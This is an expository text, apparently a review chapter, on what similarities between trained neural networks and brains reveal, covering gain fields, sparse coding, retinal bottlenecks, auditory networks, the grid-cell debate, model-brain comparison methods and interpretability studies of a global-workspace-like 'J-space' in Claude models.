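If the lamp's image lies 10° to the right of the centre of gaze and the eyes point 30° to the left, the lamp is 20° to the left of straight ahead.

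Richard Andersen had recorded from neurons in area 7a, in the parietal cortex of monkeys, that seemed to be involved in this calculation. Many of them respond to light at one place on the retina, with a strength that depends on where the eyes are pointing. One such neuron can't signal the light's direction relative to the head, because a weak response could mean that the light fell in the wrong place on the retina or that the eyes were pointing the wrong way.

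In 1988 David Zipser and Andersen trained a three-layer network to solve the problem. Its input units encoded the position of a spot on the retina and the direction of the eyes, and its output units had to give the spot's direction relative to the head. Backpropagation set the weights. Although nobody had specified how the middle-layer units should respond, they came to respond much as neurons in area 7a do. Each preferred one region of the retina, and the direction of the eyes strengthened or weakened its response.

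Zipser and Andersen had modelled the eye-direction inputs on cells from area 7a itself, so some of the resemblance may have come from the inputs. The training method seems to matter less. In 1991 Pietro Mazzoni, Andersen and Michael Jordan replaced backpropagation, which neurons probably can't carry out exactly, with a rule that sends every unit the same signal of success or failure. The middle units still resembled cells in area 7a. Alexandre Pouget and Terrence Sejnowski later showed that later layers can compute many different functions of retinal position and eye direction by taking weighted sums of the outputs of such units. The match therefore suggests that area 7a combines the two signals, but it doesn't show what the brain then computes from them.

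Also in 1988, Sidney Lehky and Sejnowski showed that a resemblance of this kind can easily mislead. They trained a network to judge the shape of a smoothly curved surface from its shading. It had 122 input units, 27 hidden units and 24 output units, which represented how strongly the surface curved and in which direction. They then tested the hidden units with bars of light, as a physiologist would test a cell in V1. Many units responded most strongly to a bar at a particular angle, as simple cells do.

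Physiologists commonly describe simple cells as detectors of edges or bars. Lehky and Sejnowski's network, however, had learned from smooth shading, and its hidden units helped to work out curvature. They concluded that it is hard to deduce what a neuron does from the stimuli that excite it. Researchers also need to know its projective field, meaning which later cells it influences and how. The network shows that units with the same responses to bars can do at least two different jobs, but it doesn't show that simple cells compute shape from shading.

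### One filter from many objectives

In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for an explanation of simple cells that involved no task like recognising objects or judging shapes. They wrote a program that rebuilds small patches of natural photographs by adding up patterns from a set. The program gradually adjusts the patterns to reduce a cost:

cost = reconstruction error + λ × penalty for activity

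The number λ sets how much activity adds to the total that the program minimizes. In a simplified example, λ is 0.5 and the penalty is the total strength of the patterns in use. Rebuilding a patch from two patterns of strength 3, with an error of 1, gives a total of 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4. Rebuilding it from ten patterns of strength 1, with an error of 0.5, gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5. The program therefore picks the version with two patterns, even though it is less accurate. Researchers call this method sparse coding.

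After training, most of the patterns were stripes at a particular angle and scale, confined to a small part of the patch. Simple cells have much the same preferences. Principal component analysis, a standard method that minimises the error without any penalty for activity, gives patterns that spread across the whole patch. So the objective matters, but several quite different objectives give the same result. AlexNet learned oriented filters by classifying objects. In 2014 Jason Yosinski and colleagues observed that networks trained on natural images nearly always learn such filters in their first layer, whether they train on labelled pictures or learn to model unlabelled ones.

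This limits what the filters can show about function. Suppose we want to know whether evolution shaped V1 to recognise objects or to describe scenes efficiently. If oriented filters would appear with a probability of 0.95 in either case, the likelihood ratio is 1, and finding them in V1 favours neither answer. The filters are better evidence about images. Bosch and colleagues use them as the classic example of an optimal solution shared by people, mice and many models because it suits natural images when energy is limited.

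The first layer of a network and the simple cells of V1 perform a similar operation on a small patch of the image. The similarity doesn't extend to how later stages use the result, which Lehky and Sejnowski's projective fields were meant to capture.

### A narrow exit from the eye

Vision networks usually lack one stage that mammals have. The cells that carry signals out of the mammalian retina typically respond to a small spot of light, are inhibited by light around it, and don't prefer edges at any particular angle. That preference mostly appears later, in V1, whereas an ordinary convolutional network has it from its first layer.

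In 2019 Jack Lindsey, Samuel Ocko, Surya Ganguli and Stéphane Deny tested whether the optic nerve could explain the difference. A human eye has roughly 100 million light-sensitive cells but only about a million nerve fibres to the brain. The researchers trained convolutional networks to sort small photographs into ten categories. The first two layers stood for the retina and the rest for the visual areas of the brain. They varied how many feature maps the model retina could pass on.

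With 32 feature maps, the model retina developed oriented filters, as networks usually do. With only a few maps, it developed units with a centre and an opposing surround, and oriented filters appeared in the next stage. The photographs and the task were the same throughout, so reducing the number of maps caused the change.

Lindsey and colleagues also varied the number of layers after the model retina. With many layers after it, the retina passed on a fairly faithful version of the picture, but with few it did more complicated processing itself. They compared this with the difference between primates, whose retinas send the brain mostly simple signals, and mice, which have smaller visual systems and many retinal cells specialised to respond to particular features.

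The researchers changed the design themselves, so they could tell which feature produced which result. Their experiment shows that a narrow exit is enough to produce a retina-like stage in a network that has to classify pictures, but not that the retina evolved as it did for this reason. Joseph Atick and Norman Redlich had already derived cells with opposing surrounds from the need to send pictures efficiently, without any classification. The model's narrowing is also a simplification, because it limits the number of features sent from each position in the picture, whereas real retinas have many types of output cell, at least 30 in mice.

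### Networks trained to hear

Josh McDermott's group at MIT has applied the same approach to hearing, varying the ear and the sounds. A musical note whose sound wave repeats 200 times a second usually contains components at 200, 400, 600 hertz and so on, called harmonics. People hear its pitch even when the 200-hertz component is missing, and they judge pitch more precisely when the low-numbered harmonics are present.

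In 2021 Mark Saddler, Ray Gonzalez and McDermott simulated the signals that the cochlea, in the inner ear, sends along the auditory nerve. They trained networks to identify, from these signals, the pitch of speech and musical instruments in background noise. They tried 400 architectures and analysed the ten that did the task best. In simulated versions of classic listening experiments, these networks reproduced many features of human judgements. The networks were selected for accuracy without using the human data, so the selection did not guarantee this similarity.

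The researchers then retrained the networks with altered simulated ears or altered sounds. Nerve fibres in the ear normally fire in time with sound waves of up to a few thousand cycles a second. When the simulated fibres lost this timing, the networks judged pitch less accurately and less like people do. Changing how sharply the cochlea separates frequencies had a much smaller effect, although many theories had treated that sharpness as important. Networks trained on unnatural sounds, or without background noise, also behaved less like people.

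Andrew Francl and McDermott (2022) did the same for locating sounds. Their networks received the signals that would reach two human ears in simulated rooms with echoes and noise. An echo arrives a little later than the original sound and from a different direction, so people rely on whatever arrives first. If two clicks come from different directions a few milliseconds apart, a listener hears one click from the direction of the first, which researchers call the precedence effect. The networks showed this effect too, unless they were trained in rooms without echoes. Removing noise or natural sounds from the training changed other aspects of how they located sounds.

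The networks trained in unnatural conditions provide a direct estimate of how often the similarity would appear without the supposed cause, which many comparisons with visual cortex lack. They are strong evidence that several quirks of human hearing are adaptations to ordinary rooms and sounds. But the experiments compare the networks' judgements, including errors, with people's, and don't compare the steps inside the networks with those in the brain's hearing areas. The networks also learned from exact answers about pitch or position, which no infant receives.

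### Grid cells and the choice of target

The longest dispute over an experiment of this kind concerns grid cells. Much evidence links their triangular firing patterns to path integration, the tracking of position from one's own movements. The obvious experiment is to train a network to do path integration and see whether grid cells appear.

In the usual set-up, a simulated animal wanders round a square arena, typically 2.2 metres across. At each step a recurrent network receives the animal's velocity and has to estimate its position. The researchers then map each unit's average activity across the arena and calculate a grid score, which is high if the map looks similar when rotated by 60°.

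Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, and a group led by Andrea Banino reported that grid-like units emerged in such networks. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, pointed out that Cueva and Wei's lattices were square, whereas those in animals are hexagonal. They also found that even the most grid-like units in Banino's network scored no higher than smoothed random noise, and that the network's activity usually froze when the simulated animal walked past where a removed wall had stood.

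Sorscher and colleagues built a simpler network. Penalizing large weights helped it keep tracking position outside the arena, and preventing negative activity helped produce very regular hexagonal grids.

They also varied the target, meaning the answer that the network had to give. It did not report coordinates. It had to activate output units modelled on place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire in one or more particular parts of an environment. Sorscher and colleagues compared three architectures, and the same pattern appeared in all of them:

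| Target for each output unit | Negative activity or connections allowed? | Pattern learned |
|---|---|---|
| A broad bump of activity around one place | yes | square grid |
| A bump with a ring of inhibition around it | yes | irregular, roughly repeating |
| A bump with a ring of inhibition around it | no | hexagonal grid |

One of the three architectures received place-cell signals but no information about movement, so it wasn't doing path integration. It still learned hexagonal grids, so the target and the ban on negative values were enough to produce them.

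The importance of the ring follows from the mathematics of waves. Any map of activity is a sum of waves, and a network that has to reproduce its targets economically gives priority to the waves that are strongest in them. Suppose the target is a bump of width σ minus a second bump twice as wide, with both scaled to the same total. In an arena without walls, the strength of each wave is

strength = e^(−σ²k²/2) − e^(−2σ²k²)

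where k is 2π divided by the wavelength. For very long waves, both terms are close to 1 and cancel. For very short waves, both are close to 0. The strength is greatest at a wavelength of about 6.5σ. With a width of 12 centimetres, that is about 78 centimetres, and three such waves at 60° to one another add up to a hexagonal grid with a spacing of about 90 centimetres. With a width of 16 centimetres the spacing would be about 120. A plain bump has only the first term, which is greatest for the longest waves, so no particular spacing stands out.

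### Eleven thousand networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration, varying the architecture, objective, targets and other settings. Most learned to track position to within 10 centimetres. Few developed anything like grid cells, even though the researchers concentrated their search on settings that earlier papers had found favourable and counted a network as a possible success if a single unit had a high enough grid score.

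Grid-like units appeared only with carefully chosen targets that had an inhibitory ring, not when the network had to report coordinates or match targets that were plain bumps. Each network usually produced grids with one spacing, set by the target's width, as the calculation above predicts. Animals have several groups of grid cells with different spacings. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the targets the variety of real place cells, with different widths and several fields per cell, the networks still tracked position well but learned no grids.

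The results also depended on small details. Earlier papers described the target as one bump minus another of equal height, but their code rescaled the bumps in a way that proved essential. Schaeffer and colleagues tried 1,086 runs with the more general form of the target, using settings near the most favourable ones. One run matched the results of the rescaled version, but two others with the same settings and different random starting weights did not. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that such networks would almost certainly not have predicted grid cells if neuroscientists hadn't already discovered them.

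Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that none of this contradicted the theory they first published in 2019. According to them, hexagonal grid cells "robustly emerge precisely when prior theory predicts they should". If a theory specifies the conditions for an effect, the effect's absence under other conditions doesn't count against it.

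In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered that the theory describes the wave content of the targets and explains little about path integration. They also disputed how robust the effect is. The reply had tested target widths between 11 and 13 centimetres. They tested widths from 8 to 20, and grids disappeared over much of that range even in networks as large as those in the reply. The other group had released code to show that plain bumps can produce lattices, but it relied on randomly silencing half the units in one layer during training. Silencing fewer units, or none, destroyed the lattices and left path integration intact. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) suggested that biological grid cells probably have a different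 origin from those in trained networks.

The two sides agree that the shape of the target matters a lot, but disagree about how reliably suitable targets work and what the original claims implied. The ban on negative activity is a fair assumption, because it holds for all neurons whatever pattern they produce. The inhibitory ring is harder to defend. Real place cells don't appear to have one, and a target chosen because it yields grids can't also provide independent evidence that a task yields them. Schaeffer and colleagues have the stronger argument when they dispute the claim that path integration by itself produces grid cells.

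Their result also lowers the value of finding a grid-like map in any one network. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, reported grid-like behaviour in networks trained on tasks unrelated to space. They took this as a sign that grid coding is an effective representation for both brains and networks. That may be so, but a pattern that appears in unrelated tasks is weak evidence that a network is doing any particular job.

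### What path integration adds

Later work suggests the hexagons were the wrong feature to test. In *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) point out that grid cells come in groups called modules. Within a module, the cells' lattices are shifted relative to one another but never rotated.

This arrangement is convenient for path integration. Suppose a cell in the module is active and the animal takes a step of 10 centimetres north. Wherever the animal is in the arena, the next cell to fire should be the one whose lattice lies 10 centimetres further north. If the lattices were rotated relative to one another, the next cell would depend on which of the first cell's firing locations the animal had started from. The arrangement is inefficient for merely recording position, however, because two places that produce the same response in one cell of a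 module also produce the same response in every other cell in it.

Theories that ask only for an efficient code can produce hexagonal grids, but the lattices come out rotated, often by about 30°. Adding path integration lines them up. Dorrell and Whittington tested this by optimising codes for position, with and without a requirement that the code support path integration. They also varied the measure of a good code. A linear measure goes on rewarding the code for separating places that are already easy to tell apart. A nonlinear one stops doing so and rewards the code for separating places that are still confused. With few neurons available, the best codes were:

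| Measure of a good code | Path integration not required | Path integration required |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | place cells | one module of grid cells |
| Nonlinear | cells that each fire in several scattered places | several modules of grid cells |

With plenty of neurons, place cells were best in every case. So grid cells depend on a task, a shortage of neurons and a suitable way of reading out the code. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models, their own and one from a group led by Schaeffer, in which several aligned modules emerge as the best solution without the modellers building them in.

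This is better evidence for task pressure than the 2018 experiments, because aligned modules are a disadvantage unless the animal has to track its movements. But similar maps don't guarantee that the cells do the same job. Some researchers found that another group of units, with striped maps, seems to carry out the path integration in standard recurrent networks that learned grids. The networks can track position without their grid cells. In mice, by contrast, deleting a receptor from the brain areas next to the hippocampus disrupted grid cells and impaired path integration, but spared other cells that respond to position.

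The evidence in animals is imperfect, and Sorscher and colleagues note that grid cells are hard to separate cleanly from their neighbours. Still, Dorrell and Whittington conclude that the brain and standard trained networks seem to use fundamentally different mechanisms. They are more optimistic in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, where they write that networks trained on path integration recover the mechanism found in flies and mammals. The cautious conclusion is more convincing because the review describes what each network's units contribute.

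### High scores from richer activity

Before the dispute, researchers had reported that networks trained with ring-shaped targets predicted neural activity in mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues found this puzzling because such networks have few grid cells and usually only one module.

They suspected that the method rewards a network for varied activity. If a network's units vary in many independent ways, a weighted mix of them can fit almost anything more easily. One measure of this variety is the participation ratio. It takes the amount of variation λ along each independent direction of a network's activity and calculates

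(sum of all λ)² ÷ sum of all λ²

Four directions with a variation of 1 each give a ratio of 4² ÷ 4 = 4. If one direction has 10 and the other three have 1 each, the ratio is 13² ÷ 103, or about 1.6, because most of the variation lies along a single direction. Networks with higher ratios scored better on the mouse data. Schaeffer and colleagues cautioned that the correlation was preliminary, but other laboratories found the same relationship in the visual cortex of macaques and in human hearing. A high score could therefore come from a rich set of units that work differently from the brain's.

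### A brain whose design is already known

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested the usual methods of comparing models with brains on a system whose workings they knew. They recorded the activity of an artificial network in place of a brain, then tested whether the methods could identify its architecture from a list of candidates.

The six architectures were three convolutional networks, a recurrent network, a transformer, and a mixer, which processed patches of the picture with fully connected layers. For each target, the candidates included a network of the same architecture, usually trained from different random weights. The conditions were much better than in a real experiment, because the recordings had no noise and the researchers sampled 3,000 units from each layer. They estimate that recordings from real visual areas cover a few hundred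 sites.

The study tested two methods: regression, which predicts the target's responses from a weighted mix of a candidate's units, and centred kernel alignment, which compares which pictures the two systems treat as similar. Regression gave the right architecture the highest score for most layers, but it favoured a network of the wrong design for several layers of three target networks. It matched some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, to the recurrent network CORnet-S. A neuroscientist who got the same result from a brain area without recurrence would have wrongly concluded that the area used it. Centred kernel alignment always gave the right architecture the highest score, though some others scored nearly as high.

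Performance also depended on the pictures. Han and colleagues measured how clearly each method singled out the correct design:

identifiability = (score of the right design − average score of the others) ÷ (sum of those two scores)

If the right design scores 0.8 and the others average 0.6, identifiability is 0.2 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.14. Identifiability was higher for realistic pictures than for the texture and noise pictures that some researchers use to compare models of the early visual areas. It was also higher in the deeper layers and when the researchers included all the target's units.

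In practice, no candidate model exactly copies the brain's design, so Han and colleagues also tested whether the methods could tell convolutional targets from transformers. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets, leaving out the targets' own architectures. The two families' scores overlapped in many layers, so the answer could depend on which networks a researcher happened to include.

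AlexNet predicted recordings from monkeys about as well as it predicted another copy of AlexNet. The method may therefore be close to its limit, and further improvements in score may reveal little about the brain's design, which should worry anyone ranking models by these scores.

Han and colleagues tested whether the methods identify architecture, which is a narrower question than whether two parts do the same job. Networks with different designs might arrive at the same procedure, which would make some of the mismatches less serious than they look, but researchers can't determine this from a single score. They recommend examining the brain's wiring separately and designing pictures that the rival architectures would respond to differently. For example, distant parts of a picture should interact in a network that combines the whole picture at once, but not in one with only local connections.

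*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) applied a similar check to a simulated zebrafish. The researchers knew its complete circuit from the eyes to the muscles. A search guided by a language model found models that predicted the fish's simulated neurons extremely well on familiar kinds of stimulus but failed on unfamiliar kinds, because they relied on statistical shortcuts. When the researchers supplied information about the circuit's structure, the search recovered the mechanism.

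### What a convincing experiment needs

An experiment on grid cells could combine the strengths of these studies. Before training any networks, the researchers would choose a feature that rival explanations wouldn't easily produce, such as aligned modules, and decide how to test for it. They would then train many networks that have to do path integration and many that only have to record position, all with the same architecture, realistic targets and different random starting weights. They would include every run in the results, even those where the network learned the task without developing grids.

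Suppose that 60 of 100 networks in the path-integration group developed aligned modules, against 5 of 100 in the other group. The likelihood ratio for path integration as the cause would be 12, which would raise a starting belief of 10% to 57%. If a different choice of target produced 60 in both groups, the ratio would be 1 and the belief would stay at 10%, however impressive the individual maps looked.

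The researchers would then silence the grid units and, in separate runs, an equal number of other units, and compare the resulting errors with those of mice whose grid cells have been disrupted. They would also need to test the procedure on artificial systems with a known mechanism, including some that track position without grid cells, to find out how often it gives the wrong answer. The hearing experiments come closest to this design, since they used networks selected for accuracy and varied the suspected causes separately. They left out the silencing and the comparison of inner steps, which are harder to do in human listeners than in mice.

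## Similarities found inside language models

Researchers can silence any part of a language model, run the same input again and inspect every step, none of which they can do with a human listener. They can therefore test what a pattern of activity does as well as what it resembles. One of the most detailed attempts is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026), which argues that the J-space, a small set of patterns that Anthropic found in its Claude models, works much like the global workspace that some neuroscientists attribute to the brain.

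Bernard Baars proposed the workspace theory in 1988, and Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed it into a theory about neurons. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processors working in parallel, and most of what they do stays inside them. People can keep their balance, for example, without being able to say how. But when information enters the shared workspace, all the processors can use it, so a person can talk about it, reason with it and plan around it. The workspace holds little at a time, so pieces of information compete to enter.

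Anthropic, which was studying its own model, invited outside researchers to comment and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Dehaene and Naccache wrote one reply, and Dehaene acknowledges using Claude to help with the first draft. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, wrote another. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote the third.

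### Five properties

Gurnee and colleagues took five properties from research on the information that people can report and reason with.

| Property | What it means | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The system can name the information when asked | Claude picks a sport and then names it |
| Deliberate control | An instruction can call up the information | Claude concentrates on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence |
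| Internal reasoning | Unspoken steps in the reasoning use it | Claude works out how many legs a web-spinning animal has |
| Flexible use | Many different tasks can use the same information | Claude names a country's capital, language and continent |
| Selectivity | Routine processing does not need it | Claude continues a passage in Spanish |

They used only the property of report to find the patterns, and then tested whether the same patterns had the other four.

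### The Jacobian lens

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, a transformer keeps a running total of its layers' outputs, called the residual stream, and the final total determines the next token. The Jacobian lens measures how a small change to the residual stream at one layer would affect the model's output, immediately or later in the text.

A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. In this one, each entry gives how much one number in the final total changes when one number in an earlier total changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues calculated such tables for a thousand short texts. They averaged them over the texts, the positions of the change and all the positions from there on:

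J = average of (change in the final total ÷ small change in the total at this layer)

To interpret a running total h at that layer, they multiply it by J and apply the model's own last step, a table U that gives every token a score:

token scores = softmax(U × normalise(J × h))

Normalising rescales the numbers, and the softmax turns the scores into shares, as it does in attention. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones this activity tends to make the model output, whether or not it outputs them this time.

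Averaging removes effects that depend on a particular text. Suppose a small change in one direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 in three unrelated texts. The average is 0.3, so the lens links that direction to "spider". Another direction might raise the score by 0.9 in one text and lower it by 0.5 and 0.4 in the others. Its average is zero, so the lens doesn't link it to "spider".

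The lens gives every token its own direction, a particular mix of units. The J-space consists of the patterns made by adding together a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. These patterns account for at most about 10% of the variation in the model's activity. They carry useful content only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. Earlier, the lens mostly returns noise, and later it returns the token the model is about to produce.

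### Replacing one concept with another

In the test of report, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When the researchers swapped the activity along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions and left everything else unchanged, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, the substitute was among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

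That result is unsurprising, because the researchers had defined the lens by its effect on what the model says. They learned more by measuring the model's activity for a concept without the lens. They split this activity into a part inside the J-space, which held only 6–7% of the variation, and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part put the substitute among the top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the much larger outside part did so in only 5%. Even that effect disappeared when the researchers held the relevant J-space activity at its original values.

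The tests of reasoning used questions with an unstated middle step. To say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, a model must first identify the animal as a spider. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions like this, swaps produced the predicted new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

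Swapping the middle step, "spider", took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, "8". This suggests that the model used "spider" before it had the answer, and it makes it less likely that the swap worked only because the "spider" direction contains a little of the direction for "8".

To test flexible use, the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the same way in questions about the capital, the language and the continent, and all three answers changed to match. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the right new answer in only 76 of 192 trials. Doubling its strength raised this to 101. The swap worked best for countries and badly for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

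Deliberate control had the weakest support. When Claude was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "orange" and "lemon". A concept appeared less often when Claude was told to ignore it than when it was told to focus on it, but more often than when the concept was not mentioned. People told not to think of a white bear also have trouble suppressing the thought. However, mentioning the concept sometimes had almost as much effect as telling Claude to focus on it, so some of the apparent control may be an effect of having just read the word.

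### What routine processing does without

The researchers also looked for tasks that should not need the J-space. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read the question that followed. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. However, the swap did not change the Spanish words of the passage, so the model had another source of information for the continuation.

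A test with line lengths avoids that difficulty. A language model can learn to continue text with lines of roughly equal width by breaking lines at about the right place, which requires keeping track of how many characters it has written. While Claude was only continuing such a text, no numbers appeared in the J-space. When it had to state the length of a line, numbers appeared there, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. Making the same replacement at every position in the text did not affect where it broke lines.

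Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the J-space more broadly by removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before on multiple-choice exam questions, classifying the sentiment of a text and finding answers in a passage. It did much worse at translating, summarising, completing analogies and writing sonnets, where it fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5. Its score on questions that required an unwritten intermediate step dropped to nearly zero at the strongest suppression setting. Its score on arithmetic word problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because the steps were then in the text instead of the J-space.

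The division between flexible and automatic tasks is partly circular. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a language model's automatic tasks could be defined as those that don't need the J-space. Tasks defined this way are bound to survive suppression of the J-space, so their survival can't support the theory. Survival counts as evidence only for tasks classified beforehand on other grounds. Some of the results would also surprise a psychologist, since few people answer multiple-choice exams automatically.

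Dehaene and Naccache proposed further tests based on ones that psychologists use with people. In one, people have to avoid a response that comes to mind automatically, which according to the theory requires the workspace. Anthropic adapted it by giving Claude passages that implied a concept. For example, a passage described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and Claude had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the direction for "France" from the early workspace layers barely affected Claude's ability to name France, but made it fail to avoid France about five times as often. Removing it from the late layers made Claude less likely to say "France" under either instruction.

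This is better evidence than most of the other results, because the theory predicted that avoidance would need the workspace and naming might not. But it didn't predict which layers of a transformer would do the avoiding, so that part of the pattern was easier to fit to the theory afterwards.

### Workspaces that engineers build

Other researchers have designed workspaces into AI systems, as Hugo Chateau-Laurent and Rufin VanRullen did in *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace* (2025). Their network has separate modules for taking in a number, adding one to it and giving the answer, all connected through a shared workspace. A controller learns which module should use the workspace at each step. To add 4 to 3, the network can load the 3, send it through the adding module four times and send the 7 to the answer module, much as Block's multiplier works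 by repeated addition. The network did better than a standard transformer on sums that were not in its training data, and it had fewer adjustable connections.

Results from a model with a built-in workspace suggest that a workspace can be useful, but they can't show that learning systems tend to develop one. The modules, the shared space and the rule that information must pass through it were all there before training. Dehaene and Naccache find the Claude result more interesting because nobody imposed the J-space on the model. They suggest that a workspace may be a universal solution for systems that must chain steps of reasoning, reuse intermediate results and report on their own processing. Gurnee and colleagues also conclude that learning systems may converge on this organisation under the right computational pressures.

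### How strong the case for convergence is

The J-space was present in the model before Anthropic trained it to act as an assistant, so learning to predict text was enough to produce it. Neither the architecture nor the training objective required a small privileged set of patterns. Although report guided the search, the patterns could have failed the other tests, as activity outside the J-space mostly did.

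However, the transformer's designers did build one part of the workspace, a shared channel called the residual stream that every layer reads from and writes to. Nanda argues that we should therefore expect something like a working memory. A model that computes in several steps has to store intermediate results, which can reach later layers only through the residual stream. If many circuits need the same result, storing it in a consistent form is efficient. This argument appeals to task pressure, but it also depends on a particular architecture, and a brain has no single channel of that kind.

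Training seems to have made the J-space special within the channel. In the middle layers, the next layer's feedforward part amplified J-space directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. It did not amplify the outputs of single units in this way.

The properties tested also came from the theory, and they overlap. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long point out that we should expect the lens to pick out directions with large effects inside the model, perhaps for different reasons in each case. If so, finding that these directions influence many tasks would tell us little about a workspace. The evidence of selectivity is the best answer to this objection, because a direction that merely had large effects should have disrupted the line breaks too.

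In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache asked for evidence of ignition, a sudden, widespread burst of activity. In people, a faint image that is just strong enough to see produces either such a burst in the brain or very little activity. To test for this, Anthropic gave Claude blends of two country names in varying proportions. The early layers reflected the proportions fairly smoothly. From about 38% of the way through the network, the activity settled near one country or the other, even for evenly balanced blends. This matches the theory, but Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work in which Janiak and colleagues found similar sharp boundaries in the middle layers of language models. If such boundaries are common, they are weaker evidence for the workspace account than they seem.

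Other features that the theory describes are missing from Claude. Gurnee and colleagues did not find clearly separate specialist modules. Information also moves through the layers in one direction, whereas the brain's workspace is thought to depend on loops that keep a signal going. They argue that a stack of layers can imitate a loop for a limited number of steps. But a transformer can also use attention to look up anything earlier in the text, while human working memory fades within seconds. Claude therefore largely doesn't need a workspace to keep information alive, which is part of the workspace's role in the theory.

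All of these tests compare a language model with a theory about the brain, not with brain recordings. Butlin and colleagues note that the theory's account of modules and broadcasting is disputed even for humans. If the theory is wrong about people, Claude might have a workspace and still not resemble the brain in this respect.

### A set, a stream or a workspace

Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims, each stronger than the one before:

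- Some of the model's representations are accessible, in that the model can report them and use them flexibly. This is a privileged set.
- Those representations also form a unified stream, for example because they share mechanisms, compete for limited room and influence what enters next.
- The stream also has the structure that the theory describes, with specialised modules, a bottleneck, broadcasting to every module, and current contents that help to select new ones. This is a workspace in the full sense.

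They think the paper strongly supports the first claim and offers suggestive evidence for the second. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at a time, and one or two in any single layer, so space seems limited. But these counts include only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the model may be holding others that the lens can't detect.

The paper also identified the 1% of attention heads in the workspace layers that best copy J-space patterns from one token to another. When the researchers silenced these heads, the model's rate of reporting an injected concept fell from 54% to 9%. Silencing randomly chosen heads did not reduce it. Butlin and colleagues respond that the heads were selected on average scores, so each might carry only fragments of the J-space. They do not object to the name "global workspace", but they consider the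 evidence for a unified structure inconclusive.

The evidence best supports the claim that Claude has a privileged set of patterns, which is still a substantial finding. These patterns do some of the jobs that the theory assigns to the workspace, but the evidence does not yet show that one component does them all in the way the theory describes.

### Checks on other models

Nanda, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, used an advance draft shared by Anthropic to repeat some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. Swaps had a weak effect on verbal report, and tests of deliberate control had moderate success. Tests in which the model worked across languages succeeded, but those with poetry and multi-step arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks experimental error or Qwen's weaker abilities could explain the failures.

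On questions with an unspoken middle step, swapping the answer in Qwen worked better than swapping the middle step. A model might name the capital of the country that makes champagne by combining a general sense of Frenchness with the idea of a capital, without first identifying France. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy, but the Qwen experiment still doesn't demonstrate step-by-step reasoning. The claim that Claude reasons step by step depends on the evidence that the middle step acts in earlier layers.

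*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applied the lens to a small open model, Gemma 3 4B. For a sentence about the animal that spins webs, "spiders" became the top word in layers 22 to 24 of 34, followed by words such as "legs". The example did not include a swap, so it shows that the lens can read such a model, but it doesn't show that the model uses what the lens reads. According to the article, the evidence is too weak to say that training rediscovered the brain's workspace.

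Anthropic has released code and a demonstration for open models, so outsiders can test the claims further. Nanda's results suggest that the basic phenomenon is not unique to Claude, though the finer details may be.

### Counting characters and searching memory

The mechanism behind Claude's line breaks is an example of a discovered similarity. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Wes Gurnee and other Anthropic researchers studied this mechanism in an earlier Claude model. They found patterns that each respond to a limited range of positions along a line, such as around the 40th character, and together cover the whole line. The researchers compared these patterns with place cells in the hippocampus. Other patterns respond when the end of the line is a certain distance away, and these resemble boundary cells, which fire near walls.

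The researchers called the analogies imperfect. A position in a line of text has one dimension, whereas an animal moves in at least two. The patterns are directions spread over many units rather than single cells, and those for higher counts respond to wider ranges, which resembles how animals represent number more than how they represent place. The model works out its position from the lengths of earlier tokens, which it can look up all at once, while an animal has to update its position as it moves.

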